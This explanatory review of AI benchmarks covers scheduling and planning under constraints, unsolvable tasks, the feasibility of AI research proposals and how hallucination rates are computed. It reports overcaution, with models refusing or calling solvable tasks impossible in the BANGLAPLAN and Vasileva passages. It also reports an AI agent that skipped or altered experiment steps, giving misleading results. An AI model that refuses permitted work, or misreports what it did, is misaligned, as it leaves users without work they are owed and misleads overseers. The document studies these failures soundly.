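Writing code instead of a direct schedule helped three models and hurt six. The average barely changed, from 16.5% to 17.4%. GPT-5.4's largest gain was on job-shop problems, from 0% to 100%, but it fell from 56.5% to 44.9% on four-week nurse rostering. Qwen3.5-27B dropped from about 60% to under 2% on both kinds of nurse rostering.

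A likely reason is that a solver enforces only the constraints in the code. If the model leaves out a rule about rest days, the solver can return a schedule that breaks it. Job-shop problems repeat a few kinds of rule many times, which is easy to express in code. The four-week rosters have 21 categories of rule and requirement, so the model has many more chances to leave one out or get it wrong.

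Kang (2025), in *Scaling LLM Planning*, found similarly large differences in how well older open models translated planning problems into a structured form that a planning program could use. Two models translated the problems every time without omitting or inventing anything, while three failed to produce a readable translation in more than 90% of attempts.

Tso and colleagues consider solver code more reliable than direct answers for most practical uses. SCHEDBench supports this for GPT-5.4, but a model that cannot write the constraints down correctly may do better answering directly. The models ran at their default settings, so some of the difference between the direct scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 may come from how much each reasons by default. Rewording and reordering the problems lowered GPT-5.5's direct score on the 470 problems from 84.0% to 61.5%.

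### When one decision limits the next

Research on this problem usually starts with two older tests, PlanBench (2023) and TravelPlanner (2024). PlanBench uses problems written in PDDL, a formal language for describing actions and goals to planning software. In the 2026 TravelPlanner run described earlier, 35% of the plans met all eight commonsense constraints.

*WorldTravel*, published in February 2026, makes the constraints depend more heavily on each other. For example, a 10:30 museum entry can push lunch past noon, which leaves less time for an afternoon tour that starts only at fixed hours. Its trips have more than 15 constraints on average, compared with about three in TravelPlanner by the paper's count, which apparently leaves out the commonsense ones. GPT-5.2 had the highest feasibility rate of ten models, at 32.67%. On a sample of 30 tasks, five people with graduate-level education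 produced feasible plans about 78% of the time.

GPT-5.2 met about 78% of the hard constraints on average. If a trip had eight hard constraints and the model met each one independently with that probability, only 14% of plans would be feasible. The actual rate was more than twice as high, which suggests that violations are concentrated in some of the plans. One badly placed appointment can make several later ones impossible, and some trips are harder to plan than others.

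GPT-5.2 did no better on 30 of the hardest tasks when it received all the constraint values. None of the other four models in that experiment gained more than one feasible plan, and Doubao-1.8-Pro fell from four to one. Telling GPT-5.2 to ignore prices and hotel preferences raised its number of feasible plans on the full test only from 49 to 50 out of 150. It therefore struggled mostly with fitting the appointments together. Finding the values also became a problem when the models had to read them from pictures of web pages, and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 19.33%.

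The models produced feasible plans less often on tasks with more hard constraints. Their average feasibility rate was 36.3% on tasks with six or seven hard constraints, 18.3% with eight or nine, and 3.4% with ten or eleven. GPT-5.2 did better, scoring above 40% on tasks with up to nine and 13.5% on those with ten or eleven.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, studied the effect of the number of constraints more directly, using short pieces of writing instead of plans. In results published in August 2026, 15 models had to satisfy between one and twelve constraints at once, such as using exactly three paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter. A program checked every constraint, and a second program screened out sets of constraints that could not be met together.

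With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time but all eight 5.7% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.5, met every constraint less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three constraints or fewer.

Small individual failure rates are enough to cause this, as with the commonsense constraints in TravelPlanner. Vasileva found that failures within a reply were close to independent, so multiplying the individual success rates is a reasonable guide for a single model. It does not work for the 41% average, which mixes strong and weak models and easy and hard constraints. (Multiplying 41% by itself eight times gives less than 0.1%, far below the observed 5.7%.)

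Each added constraint also made the others slightly harder to meet. The average success rate per constraint started at about 72% and fell by roughly 8% of its value with each addition. With five attempts, three of the models could handle only one or two more constraints, because they tended to fail on the same prompts again.

### Constraints that appear along the way

People often mention a constraint only when a plan breaks it. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, June 2026) reproduces this with 307 household tasks. For example, a model asked to remove wrinkles from a suit might suggest an iron, then learn that the house has no iron or that the user worries about tools that get very hot. It then revises the plan and tries again. In the main setting, each task has about 20 hidden constraints from the available tools and 22 from the user's preferences.

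GPT-5, the best of ten models, ended with a plan that broke no constraint on 89.58% of tasks, but its accuracy was 67.75%. To count as accurate, a plan also had to score at least four out of five for tool availability, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. The gap was larger for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 91.21% on constraints and 34.53% on accuracy. A list of constraints may not capture everything that makes a plan workable, since a plan for removing wrinkles from a suit can avoid every forbidden tool and still leave the suit wrinkled.

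The models sometimes broke constraints they had already learned about. Liu and colleagues tested whether forgetting was the main problem by repeating all the known constraints at every turn. This typically raised the share of plans that broke no constraint by 5% to 15%, but raised accuracy by less than 3% for three of the four models. In another experiment, they told models which quality scores were too low. Accuracy rose by about 10%, but many of the revised plans broke constraints that the earlier versions had met.

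These results are less certain than those from *ConstraintBench* or SCHEDBench because language models judged both the constraints and the quality of the plans. But Liu and colleagues found the quality scores consistent with human ratings.

### Tasks with no solution

Sometimes no plan can meet all the constraints, and the right reply is that the task cannot be done. *BANGLAPLAN* (Masud, Alam and Islam, October 2026) includes such tasks in its test. In one example, a student has to print her exam admission card at a shop that opens at 8:00, which takes ten minutes, and then travel for 25 minutes to the exam centre. She can arrive at 8:35 at the earliest, so a feasible plan exists if the gate closes at 8:45 but not if it closes at 8:30.

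The test has 1,000 problems written in Bangla, of which 744 have a solution and 256 do not. A model needs a separate score on each group, because a model that calls every problem impossible would get all 256 unsolvable ones right and score 25.6% overall. Seven of the 11 model configurations that Masud and colleagues tested scored lower than that.

| Model | Solvable: correct plan | Solvable: wrongly called impossible | Unsolvable: correctly called impossible | Unsolvable: gave a plan anyway |
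|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.4% | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 82.7% | 2.6% | 92.2% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 76.9% | 2.0% | 90.2% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, without reasoning | 19.5% | 41.0% | 64.1% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.9% | 4.0% | 6.2% | 84.8% |

(The remaining answers were wrong plans or had formatting errors.)

Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B recognised 64.1% of the unsolvable problems, but it also rejected 41.0% of the solvable ones, so part of its success on the unsolvable problems came from rejecting so many problems overall. Vasileva found a related problem in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, where about half of the failures on satisfiable prompts were refusals. Llama 3.1 8B had the opposite fault and nearly always produced a plan.

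GPT-6.1 Sol scored 98.7% overall with reasoning effort set to low, far above the feasibility rates in *ConstraintBench* and *WorldTravel*. Progress since February 2026 probably explains some of the difference, but the tasks differ too much to tell how much. GPT-6 Luna's share of correct plans still fell from 96.0% on the easiest solvable problems to 69.0% on the hardest.

BANGLAPLAN also marks some feasible plans wrong, because each solvable problem has one accepted answer, fixed by an objective and a tie-breaking rule. GPT-6.1 Sol made 13 errors. It labelled six solvable problems impossible and gave wrong plans for six others, but only two of those plans broke a hard constraint. One had a team returning at 20:50 when the deadline was 20:30, and the other left 40 minutes between two medical tests instead of the required 45. If every feasible plan counted as correct, its score on the solvable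 problems would be 98.9%. The remaining error was a plan for an unsolvable problem with a budget of 61,799 taka. The plan exceeded the budget by one taka, although its answer gave the total as 60,300.

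## Research proposals whose feasibility people must judge

A program can check a baking schedule against a stated deadline, but no one writes a complete list of what could stop a research project. Suppose a model proposes testing a new way of prompting chatbots in Yoruba by having 50 native speakers rate the answers. A laboratory with a budget and contacts in Lagos could do this, but a student with one month and no money probably could not. If the proposal relies on a set of test questions that does not exist, nobody could carry it out as written. A reviewer has to guess what the project would need and whether the people doing it would have it, and some obstacles only appear once the work starts.

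Feasibility is also easy to confuse with success. If the student runs every experiment and the new instructions work no better than the old ones, the project was feasible but the method was ineffective. Researchers have carried out AI-generated proposals to test whether they are effective, but evidence on feasibility still comes mostly from people and models reading the proposals.

### How feasible the proposals look on paper

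In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 natural language processing researchers each write a proposal for a new way of prompting, or instructing, a language model. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same seven topics, which included reducing bias and solving mathematical problems. For each topic, the program drafted 4,000 short ideas, only about 200 of them distinct, then expanded the distinct ones into full proposals and ranked them.

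All the proposals followed one template, which asked for a step-by-step experiment plan. A model then rewrote them in a uniform style to hide who had written them. In a small check, experts trying to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right only half the time. Seventy-nine researchers then wrote 298 reviews without knowing where each proposal came from.

The review form defined feasibility as how easily a typical PhD student in computer science could carry out the project within one to two months, with plenty of paid access to commercial models but few graphics processors of their own. A score of 1 meant the project was impossible, 6 meant the student could do it with reasonable planning, and 10 meant it would take a few days of easy work. Reviewers had less to guess because they all judged proposals against the same resources.

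| Proposals | Novelty (1–10) | Feasibility (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by researchers | 4.84 | 6.61 |
| Written by AI, top-ranked by the program | 5.64 | 6.34 |
| Written by AI, chosen by one of the study's authors | 5.81 | 6.44 |

The AI proposals scored significantly higher on novelty. They scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance. Reviewers' overall scores correlated only weakly with feasibility (0.10, where 1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.73 for novelty. An original proposal could therefore score well overall even if the reviewer doubted it was feasible.

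A more recent comparison, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, November 2026), found a wider gap. Eleven experienced reviewers rated 96 proposals from six models and 96 papers that researchers had published that year, all from four areas of computing. None of the models was among the strongest available. On a scale of 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 63.8 for feasibility and 50.4 for expected success, while the papers averaged 75.4 and 70.7. Reviewers rated expected success by choosing one of five probability bands, so the score is not a percentage chance. A score of 50 corresponds to the middle band, a 30% to 50% chance of success.

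This comparison favours the papers because they describe completed research, and the reviewers read their abstracts, which often report results. Projects that fail also tend not to become papers. The blinding was weak. Reviewers labelled the proposals as AI-generated 86% of the time and the papers 39% of the time, and that suspicion may have lowered the proposals' scores. In the 2024 study, neither the researchers nor the AI had run any experiments, so its smaller gap comes from a fairer comparison, though the study tested a much older model.

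### What stands in the way of carrying them out

Si and colleagues also used a model to group the reviewers' written comments and checked the groups by hand. They list missing implementation details among the common faults of the AI proposals. One reviewer could not see how to calculate a weighted sum that the method required. Another found an idea so general that they couldn't answer one of the questions on the form. The AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, so lack of space doesn't explain the missing details. Missing detail also makes feasibility harder to judge, because a reviewer can't object to a step that the proposal never describes.

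Other proposals made unrealistic assumptions, such as that a model can usually recognise its own false statements. Some needed too many resources, although the prompt included an instruction to consider feasibility. One proposed further training BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which would take far more graphics processors than the student described on the review form had. The program had a filter for proposals that needed too much labour or hardware, but this filter and a similar one for novelty together removed only about 1% of proposals. The comments don't show how often each kind of fault occurred.

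Better evidence comes from trying to carry out the proposals. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers do this for 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. The researchers could change experimental details but not the proposed method, and they had to list every change.

| Change | In 19 human ideas | In 24 AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Different datasets | 11 | 18 |
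| Different measures of success | 5 | 13 |
| Automatic scoring instead of human raters | 0 | 6 |
| Different models tested | 10 | 12 |
| Wording of prompts added or changed | 13 | 7 |
| All changes, including other types | 56 | 74 |

The AI ideas needed an average of 3.1 changes each, and the human ideas 2.9. Many of these changes were improvements, such as testing a newer model, so the averages don't measure how many steps were infeasible. The human ideas needed more work on prompt wording, which suggests that missing detail is not unique to AI ideas.

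Some of the AI ideas contained steps that nobody could carry out. One called for a dataset that does not exist, so a factual error made part of the plan infeasible. Another included a technique that requires access to a model's inner workings, which commercial models do not provide.

Plans for human raters were a more common problem. One AI proposal, on adapting answers to different cultures, called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate the results. This counted in the proposal's favour, and one reviewer thought the analysis with native speakers could be a major contribution. But the researcher who carried out the project used a model judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation.

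Only one project ended because of the idea itself. The participant found the idea too vague and had to invent parts of the method, so Si and colleagues stopped the project and excluded it. Of the 66 people who joined, 43 finished, and the others left for personal reasons. Nearly all the ideas were therefore feasible once researchers could adjust the experiments. However, the original instructions had asked for ideas that would fit into three months, so this result is weak evidence about more ambitious proposals, such as those that need a laboratory or a large new dataset.

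### What happened to the scores after the work was done

Si and colleagues first tried to automate the experiments with an AI agent, but it often skipped or altered steps, which made the results misleading. For the 2025 study, they paid 43 researchers instead. Each researcher chose topics they knew, received a random idea from those topics and had three months to carry it out. They spent an average of 103 hours each and submitted their code and a paper of at least four pages. Then 58 experts wrote 181 reviews without knowing whether each idea came from a person or AI.

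| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The effectiveness score fell by 1.879 points for the AI ideas and 0.052 for the human ones. Before the experiments, the score was a prediction, and a 6 meant that the method had a decent chance of beating existing ones by a moderate margin on a few tests. Afterwards, it described the results. A 3 meant that the method was mostly level with existing ones, and a 5 meant that the results were mixed. The average AI idea looked promising before the experiments but scored between 3 and 5 after them.

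The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures, and the AI ideas clearly lost their lead, but it is uncertain whether they ended up worse. When each idea counts once, none of the differences in the final scores is statistically significant. The human ideas score significantly higher on effectiveness, excitement and the overall score only if each of the 181 reviews counts separately. Counting each idea once is safer because reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence.

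Part of the drop may also come from which ideas were sampled. In the full 2024 study, the AI ideas averaged about 5.5 for expected effectiveness and the human ones 5.1. The ideas that researchers carried out started further apart, at 6.0 and 4.8. When ratings are noisy, unusually high or low averages tend to move back towards the middle when the ideas are rated again. If the first ratings were pure noise, this would explain about 0.8 points of the 1.8-point difference between the two drops, which is less than half.

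Although the human average changed little, the correlation between predicted and actual effectiveness was only 0.02 across the 19 human ideas. It was 0.17 across the 24 AI ideas. These estimates are rough because the samples are small, but they give no sign that reviewers could tell from a proposal which methods would work.

Written comments suggest why. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would succeed and scored the idea on that basis. Afterwards they had results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. One reviewer objected that a method needed a great deal of computation, a feasibility concern that reviewers had almost entirely overlooked when judging ideas on paper. The switch from human raters to automatic scoring explains little, because the effectiveness scores of the AI ideas still fell by 1.92 points when the six affected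 projects were excluded.

Reviewers did not score feasibility again after the experiments, so the study can't show whether the original feasibility scores were accurate. Its results also come from one 2024 model and from a kind of research that takes few resources to try. The human ideas were not the researchers' best work. In the 2024 study, 37 of the 49 researchers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own ideas.

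### More detailed proposals, similar feasibility

Newer models write much more detailed proposals, but the proposals' rated feasibility has barely changed. This evidence comes from CUSP, a test that Wu, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (May 2026). They built it from 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, in fields from biology to physics. One type of question describes a research problem and asks the model for a method that could solve it.

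A model judge, GPT-5.4-mini with web search, rejected answers that used information from after a cutoff date. It scored the others from 0 to 10 on specificity, novelty, feasibility and alignment with the method that later succeeded. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, average specificity rose from 2.9 to 6.2 and average novelty from 2.4 to 4.9, but average alignment rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. Average feasibility stayed between 4.8 and 6.0 across all six models tested. The overall score is the average of the four, which implies that feasibility was about 5.5 for GPT-4o and 5.8 for GPT-5.4.

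One question was how to separate the benefits and side effects of painkillers that act on the same receptor as morphine. In the published advance, researchers used compounds that favour one direction of a chemical exchange at the receptor. GPT-5.4 proposed fitting a statistical model to detailed laboratory measurements and using it to design and rank new compounds. This proposal is specific and perhaps feasible, but it differs from the researchers' approach.

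The alignment score is hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues describe it in two ways. They discuss the results as if it measures how close a proposal is to the method behind the real advance, but their explanation of the scoring says it measures whether the proposal directly addresses the stated problem. A low score could therefore mean that the model found a different solution or, much more seriously, that it did not address the problem.

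The feasibility score measures only whether a model judge found the approach scientifically and technically plausible, and nobody carried out the proposals. It can't be compared directly with the 2024 scores, which people gave with a particular student and deadline in mind. The proposals may also have improved somewhat even though the score stayed flat, since a detailed proposal gives the judge more steps to object to than a vague one.

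CUSP also contains yes-or-no questions, which Wu and colleagues call "feasibility assessment", but these instead ask whether researchers will report a particular finding by a particular date. GPT-5.4 answered 49.1% correctly, and all six models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Answering "no" every time would have scored 57%.

For the questions whose correct answer is "no", Wu and colleagues altered a real finding so that the original paper no longer supported it. In the painkiller example, the altered claim was that the new compounds did not strengthen or prolong pain relief. An experiment to test that claim could be feasible, even though the published study found otherwise. The low scores show that these models were poor at predicting which findings would appear by a given date, not that half of the models' own proposals were infeasible.

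On these forecasts of 100 advances in AI, human participants answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, while GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly with the same evidence. The participants answered after many of the advances had happened. They were told to skip any they recognised, but some may still have remembered part of the answer.

### Is it a fault to depart from what researchers published?

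If a model proposes something that no researcher went on to do, it may have found a neglected opportunity or a bad idea that others sensibly avoided. Zhong and colleagues examined this question by giving six models access to research published up to the end of 2025 and comparing the more than 90,000 proposals they produced with 11,566 papers from 2026. A model summarised each proposal and paper under headings such as problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A model judge then decided whether a proposal and a paper matched under each heading.

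The table shows the share of 2026 papers with at least one match, averaged over the four fields. The first row compares the papers with each other. The other rows show two of the models, which wrote 300 proposals per field on assigned topics.

| Compared with | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 24.3% | 35.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout's proposals | 7.1% | 13.7% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
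| DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals | 2.4% | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Llama and DeepSeek both matched the papers more often on problems than on concrete approaches. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty for models is turning a known problem into an approach. But researchers also share problems far more often than approaches, because an approach is more specific. Llama's matches were around 30% of the human level for problems, approaches and plans, so it was no weaker on approaches than on problems. DeepSeek's fell from about 10% for problems to under 2% for plans, which fits the conclusion better. A larger pool of papers to match also raises the human level, although using up to 17 times as many proposals closed little of the gap.

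Matching human papers was a poor guide to quality. Llama matched the most ideas of any model, yet the expert reviewers gave its proposals an average overall rating of 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek matched far fewer and received 46.9, close to the 49.5 for the published papers. This may be because vague proposals match more easily. The judge had instructions to ignore differences in the level of detail, so a broad statement of a problem could match many papers.

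Zhong and colleagues infer that the proposals that didn't match a 2026 paper were mostly weaker ideas, not overlooked opportunities. They have some evidence for this, since unmatched proposals averaged 61.5 for feasibility and 46.6 for expected success, while matched ones averaged 66.1 and 54.2. But each group had only 48 proposals, and the differences are less than a third of a step on the reviewers' five-step scales. The success scores are also predictions reviewers made from reading the proposals, and such predictions had little relation to the results when researchers carried out the earlier ideas.

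An example from *IdeaTaste* shows why a different approach need not be worse. Some language models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Fetching an expert from slower memory takes time. One 2026 paper reduced the delay by retraining the part of the model that chooses experts, so that it reused recent ones more often. Qwen3.8-27B instead proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which experts it would need, so they could be loaded in advance. The judge counted this as a match on the problem but not on the approach. An engineer who could not retrain the model might prefer the proposal.

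Zhong and colleagues caution that low matching does not by itself mean low quality. A proposal that departs from the published record is wrong if the task is to predict what researchers will do, as in CUSP's forecasts. For someone looking for a project, the departure is at most a reason to check whether others have tried the idea or found an obstacle. A trial like the 2025 one that carried out matched and unmatched proposals under the same conditions would be a much stronger test of whether the unmatched ones are worse.

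## Factual errors: what is counted, and current rates

Factual claims are usually easier to judge than research proposals because the evidence already exists, while reviewers of a proposal have to predict what would happen if someone carried it out. Published rates of factual error still vary widely, partly because evaluators count different kinds of mistakes.

### Different mistakes need different evidence

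These examples come from more imagined replies to the couple planning a weekend in Lisbon.

| Mistake | Example | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Vasco da Gama is buried in Porto." (His tomb is in Lisbon.) | Reliable evidence about the world |
| Outdated statement | The reply gives last year's ticket price as the current one | Evidence from the right date |
| Misreported document | The couple's booking email gives check-in as 15:00, and the model's summary of it gives 13:00 | The email |
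| Invented source | The reply cites a guidebook that nobody published | A library catalogue or web search |
| Reasoning mistake | "95, 60 and 45 euros come to 210 euros." | The calculation |

An outdated price is a factual error if the reply presents it as current, because the best available evidence contradicts it. Unlike an ordinary false statement, it may come from a price the model learned correctly from its training text, and only newer information can fix it. Answer keys can also be outdated. If a museum raised its price after a tester wrote the key, a model that gave the correct new price would lose a mark.

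Misreporting a document is different from being wrong about the world. Suppose the couple paste in a brochure that dates Lisbon's great earthquake to 1775 instead of 1755. A summary that repeats 1775 contains a factual error, but it would pass a check against the brochure alone because it reports the brochure accurately. The same check would fail a summary that gives the correct date, since the brochure doesn't say 1755.

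Similarly, a reply can give the correct year for the earthquake but attribute it to a history book that does not exist. In a reasoning mistake, the model starts from true statements and reaches a false one. The wrong cost totals that GPT-5.2-pro gave in ConstraintBench were probably reasoning mistakes.

People call most of these mistakes "hallucinations". Researchers who studied automatic summaries used the word for content that the source text did not support. Chat assistants often answer without a source text, and the word came to cover false statements about the world as well. People probably use one word for both because in each case the model produces fluent but unsupported text.

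The definitions still conflict. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that compares answers with authoritative sources, and contrasts it with work that defines a hallucination as a contradiction of the model's input or training data. Under that definition, an outdated price that matches the training data would not be a hallucination.

Artificial Analysis, the independent testing firm that runs AA-Omniscience, uses "hallucination" in two senses. In AA-Omniscience, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a factual question. In Harvey LAB-AA, the firm's version of a legal test, it is a mistake that judges find by comparing the model's work with the documents supplied for the task, and one serious hallucination cancels all credit for that piece of work. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

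### Splitting a long answer into claims

A long reply can hold dozens of statements, some true and some false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to score such replies. To see how it works, suppose a reply contains this sentence: "The Carmo convent, founded in 1389, lost its roof in the 1775 earthquake and now houses an archaeological museum."

1. A model splits the sentence into atomic claims: the convent dates from 1389, an earthquake brought down its roof, that earthquake struck in 1775, and the convent now houses an archaeological museum.
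2. The checker looks for evidence about each claim. In FActScore, the evidence comes from Wikipedia.
3. A person or a model labels each claim as supported or not supported. Here only the date of the earthquake fails.
4. The score is the share of claims with support, which is three out of four, or 75%.

Min and colleagues tried this on short biographies. In early 2023, Wikipedia supported only 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's.

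Wikipedia has no article on most guesthouses or minor officials. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces SAFE, a checker that searches the web. A model first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "it" with "the Carmo convent", and drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it writes a Google query, reads the results and can search again before choosing a label. OpenAI's web-connected judge also searches for evidence.

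The score depends on how the model splits the text. If the model kept "an earthquake in 1775 brought down the roof" as one claim, the Carmo sentence would score two out of three, or 67%, even though the mistake is the same.

Claims with no evidence either way are a bigger problem. Both FActScore and SAFE label them "not supported", along with contradicted claims. But a reply might correctly say that a guesthouse has a green door even if no web page records it. Suppose a reply makes 100 claims, of which 85 are supported, 5 are contradicted and 10 have no evidence either way. The error rate is 5% if only contradicted claims count as errors, 15% if all unsupported claims do, and 5.6% (5 out of 90) if the 10 uncertain claims are left out. A published rate of "unsupported claims" is therefore an upper limit on the rate of false ones, provided that the checker labels the other claims correctly.

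Checking claims one at a time can also miss errors in how the claims are combined. If two Portuguese painters share a name, a model might write a biography that gives one painter's birthplace and the other's famous works. A checker would find support for each claim somewhere on the web, even though the biography matches neither painter.

Finally, the share of supported claims takes no account of what the reply leaves out. A model that wrote only "The Carmo convent is in Lisbon" would score 100%. Wei and colleagues tried to correct for this by also rewarding the number of true claims. Let S be the number of supported claims, N the number of unsupported ones and K the number of facts a reader would want. Then

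precision P = S / (S + N)

recall R = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2PR / (P + R)

If K is 64, a reply with only 16 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.25, and scores 0.40. A reply with 56 supported claims and 14 unsupported ones scores 0.84, even if all 14 are false. Whether the longer reply should score higher depends on the reader. The formula also counts any supported claim that is relevant to the question, so a plan for visiting the tile museum could reach 64 supported claims without mentioning that visitors must book ahead.

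### Grading short answers

When models write freely, their answers make different claims, so two models are rarely tested on the same facts. Tests made up of short factual questions, such as AA-Omniscience, avoid this because every model gets the same questions.

The test needs questions with a single short answer. For the original version, an automated agent built on GPT-5 took facts from authoritative sources in 42 topics across six domains, including law, health and software engineering, then revised or removed ambiguous questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. Jackson and colleagues also checked that the questions were difficult by trying them on models from several companies.

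The model under test answers from memory, without web access. It is told to give only the answer, and to say so if it does not know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A second model compares the reply with the reference answer and assigns one of four grades. The table shows Jackson and colleagues' examples for a question about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu (a unit of heat) per short ton.

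| Grade | Reply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "24.8" | Matches the reference answer |
| Partially correct | "25" | Accurate, but the question asked for one decimal place |
| Incorrect | "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | Contradicts the reference answer |
| Not attempted | "I'm not certain of the exact value" | The model abstained |

The boundaries between grades are not always clear. In the 2025 grading instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference answer is "28 million". The answer "1.5" for software version 1.5.0 counts as incorrect, even though the instructions describe it as "correct but incomplete". An answer that the model does not know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could be Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, is graded "not attempted", although Ginet is right. Such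 cases may be rare, but they affect how much a test penalizes vague and hedged answers.

This method compares models cleanly but covers very little of what they normally write. It cannot catch a false aside in a long reply, because the model has to give only the answer. The questions are also hard enough that Jackson and colleagues expect only an expert to know the answers. An error rate from AA-Omniscience therefore does not estimate how often an assistant is wrong about everyday matters, especially if the assistant can search the web.

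### Three scores from the same answers

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the number of partially correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of abstentions. Artificial Analysis calculates

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Accuracy and the net score cover all the questions. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as correct ones scores 0. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none.

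Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 at its maximum effort setting, which lets it reason longest. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is that 12% as a share of the 21% it didn't answer correctly, or about 57%. Because the two published scores are rounded, the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

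The arithmetic reproduces the published score of an older model, Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the model had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% on the previous version of the test. These figures imply that 23.8% of all its answers were wrong and that its net score was 43.4. The results page listed 43. The model attempted 93.4% of the questions and abstained on the other 6.6%, so about 2.4% of its answers must have been partially correct.

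### Does a 57% hallucination rate mean that most answers are false?

Fable 5.2 gave about 79 correct answers for every 12 wrong ones on this test, so its definite answers were wrong about 13% of the time. The 57% covers only the minority of questions that it could not answer correctly.

Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort both have hallucination rates of 4%, the lowest on the current version. When they cannot give the correct answer, they nearly always abstain or give a partial answer.

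They also get fewer questions right. The three highest net scores all belong to Fable 5.2 at different effort settings, and the lowest of the three is 64. Argon, with a 4% hallucination rate, would beat that score if its accuracy were above about 66%, so its accuracy can be no higher than that. The table compares Fable with Argon on 1,000 questions, using this upper limit for Argon's accuracy.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Wrong, among correct and wrong answers |
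|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 790 | 120 | 90 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort, at best | 660 | 14 | 326 | 2% |

If Argon's accuracy were only 50%, it would give 20 wrong answers instead of 14, which is still far fewer than Fable's 120.

A lawyer who will check every answer may prefer Fable, because it is more likely to point to the right case. Someone who will act on the answer without checking has good reason to prefer Argon. For that person, the share of definite answers that are wrong matters more than the hallucination rate.

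The net score assumes that one wrong answer cancels one correct answer. On the figures in the table, Fable scores 67 and Argon about 65. If each wrong answer cancelled one and a half correct ones, Fable would score 61 and Argon about 64. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the penalty could instead be reduced to half a point, partly because a model that refused every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 models at the test's launch.

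Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, an average of nine tests, but uses a different formula there. It gives accuracy twice the weight of the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. Fable would score about 67 out of 100 under this formula. Argon has a non-hallucination rate of 96%, so it would need an accuracy of only about 53% to match Fable. The ranking of the two models can therefore depend on the formula, even with the same answers and grades.

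A low hallucination rate can also hide a lack of knowledge, since a model that always abstained would have a rate of 0% but be useless. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current version, at 8%. The even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the previous version, at 1%.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 5 of every 9 questions on which it now abstains or is only partially correct. It would give the same number of wrong answers, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% (12 out of 21) to 75% (12 out of 16). Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The newer model gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and the net score stayed at about 43.

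### The same model at different effort settings

More reasoning made little difference to Fable 5.2's results. The wrong answers and hallucination rates in this table follow from the two published scores.

| Effort setting | Accuracy | Net score | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 79% | 67 | About 12% | About 57% |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | About 13% | About 59% |
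| High | 77% | 64 | About 13% | About 57% |

The differences between the hallucination rates are much smaller than the uncertainty from rounding. The model may be slightly more accurate at higher effort, but there is no sign that it becomes more likely to abstain.

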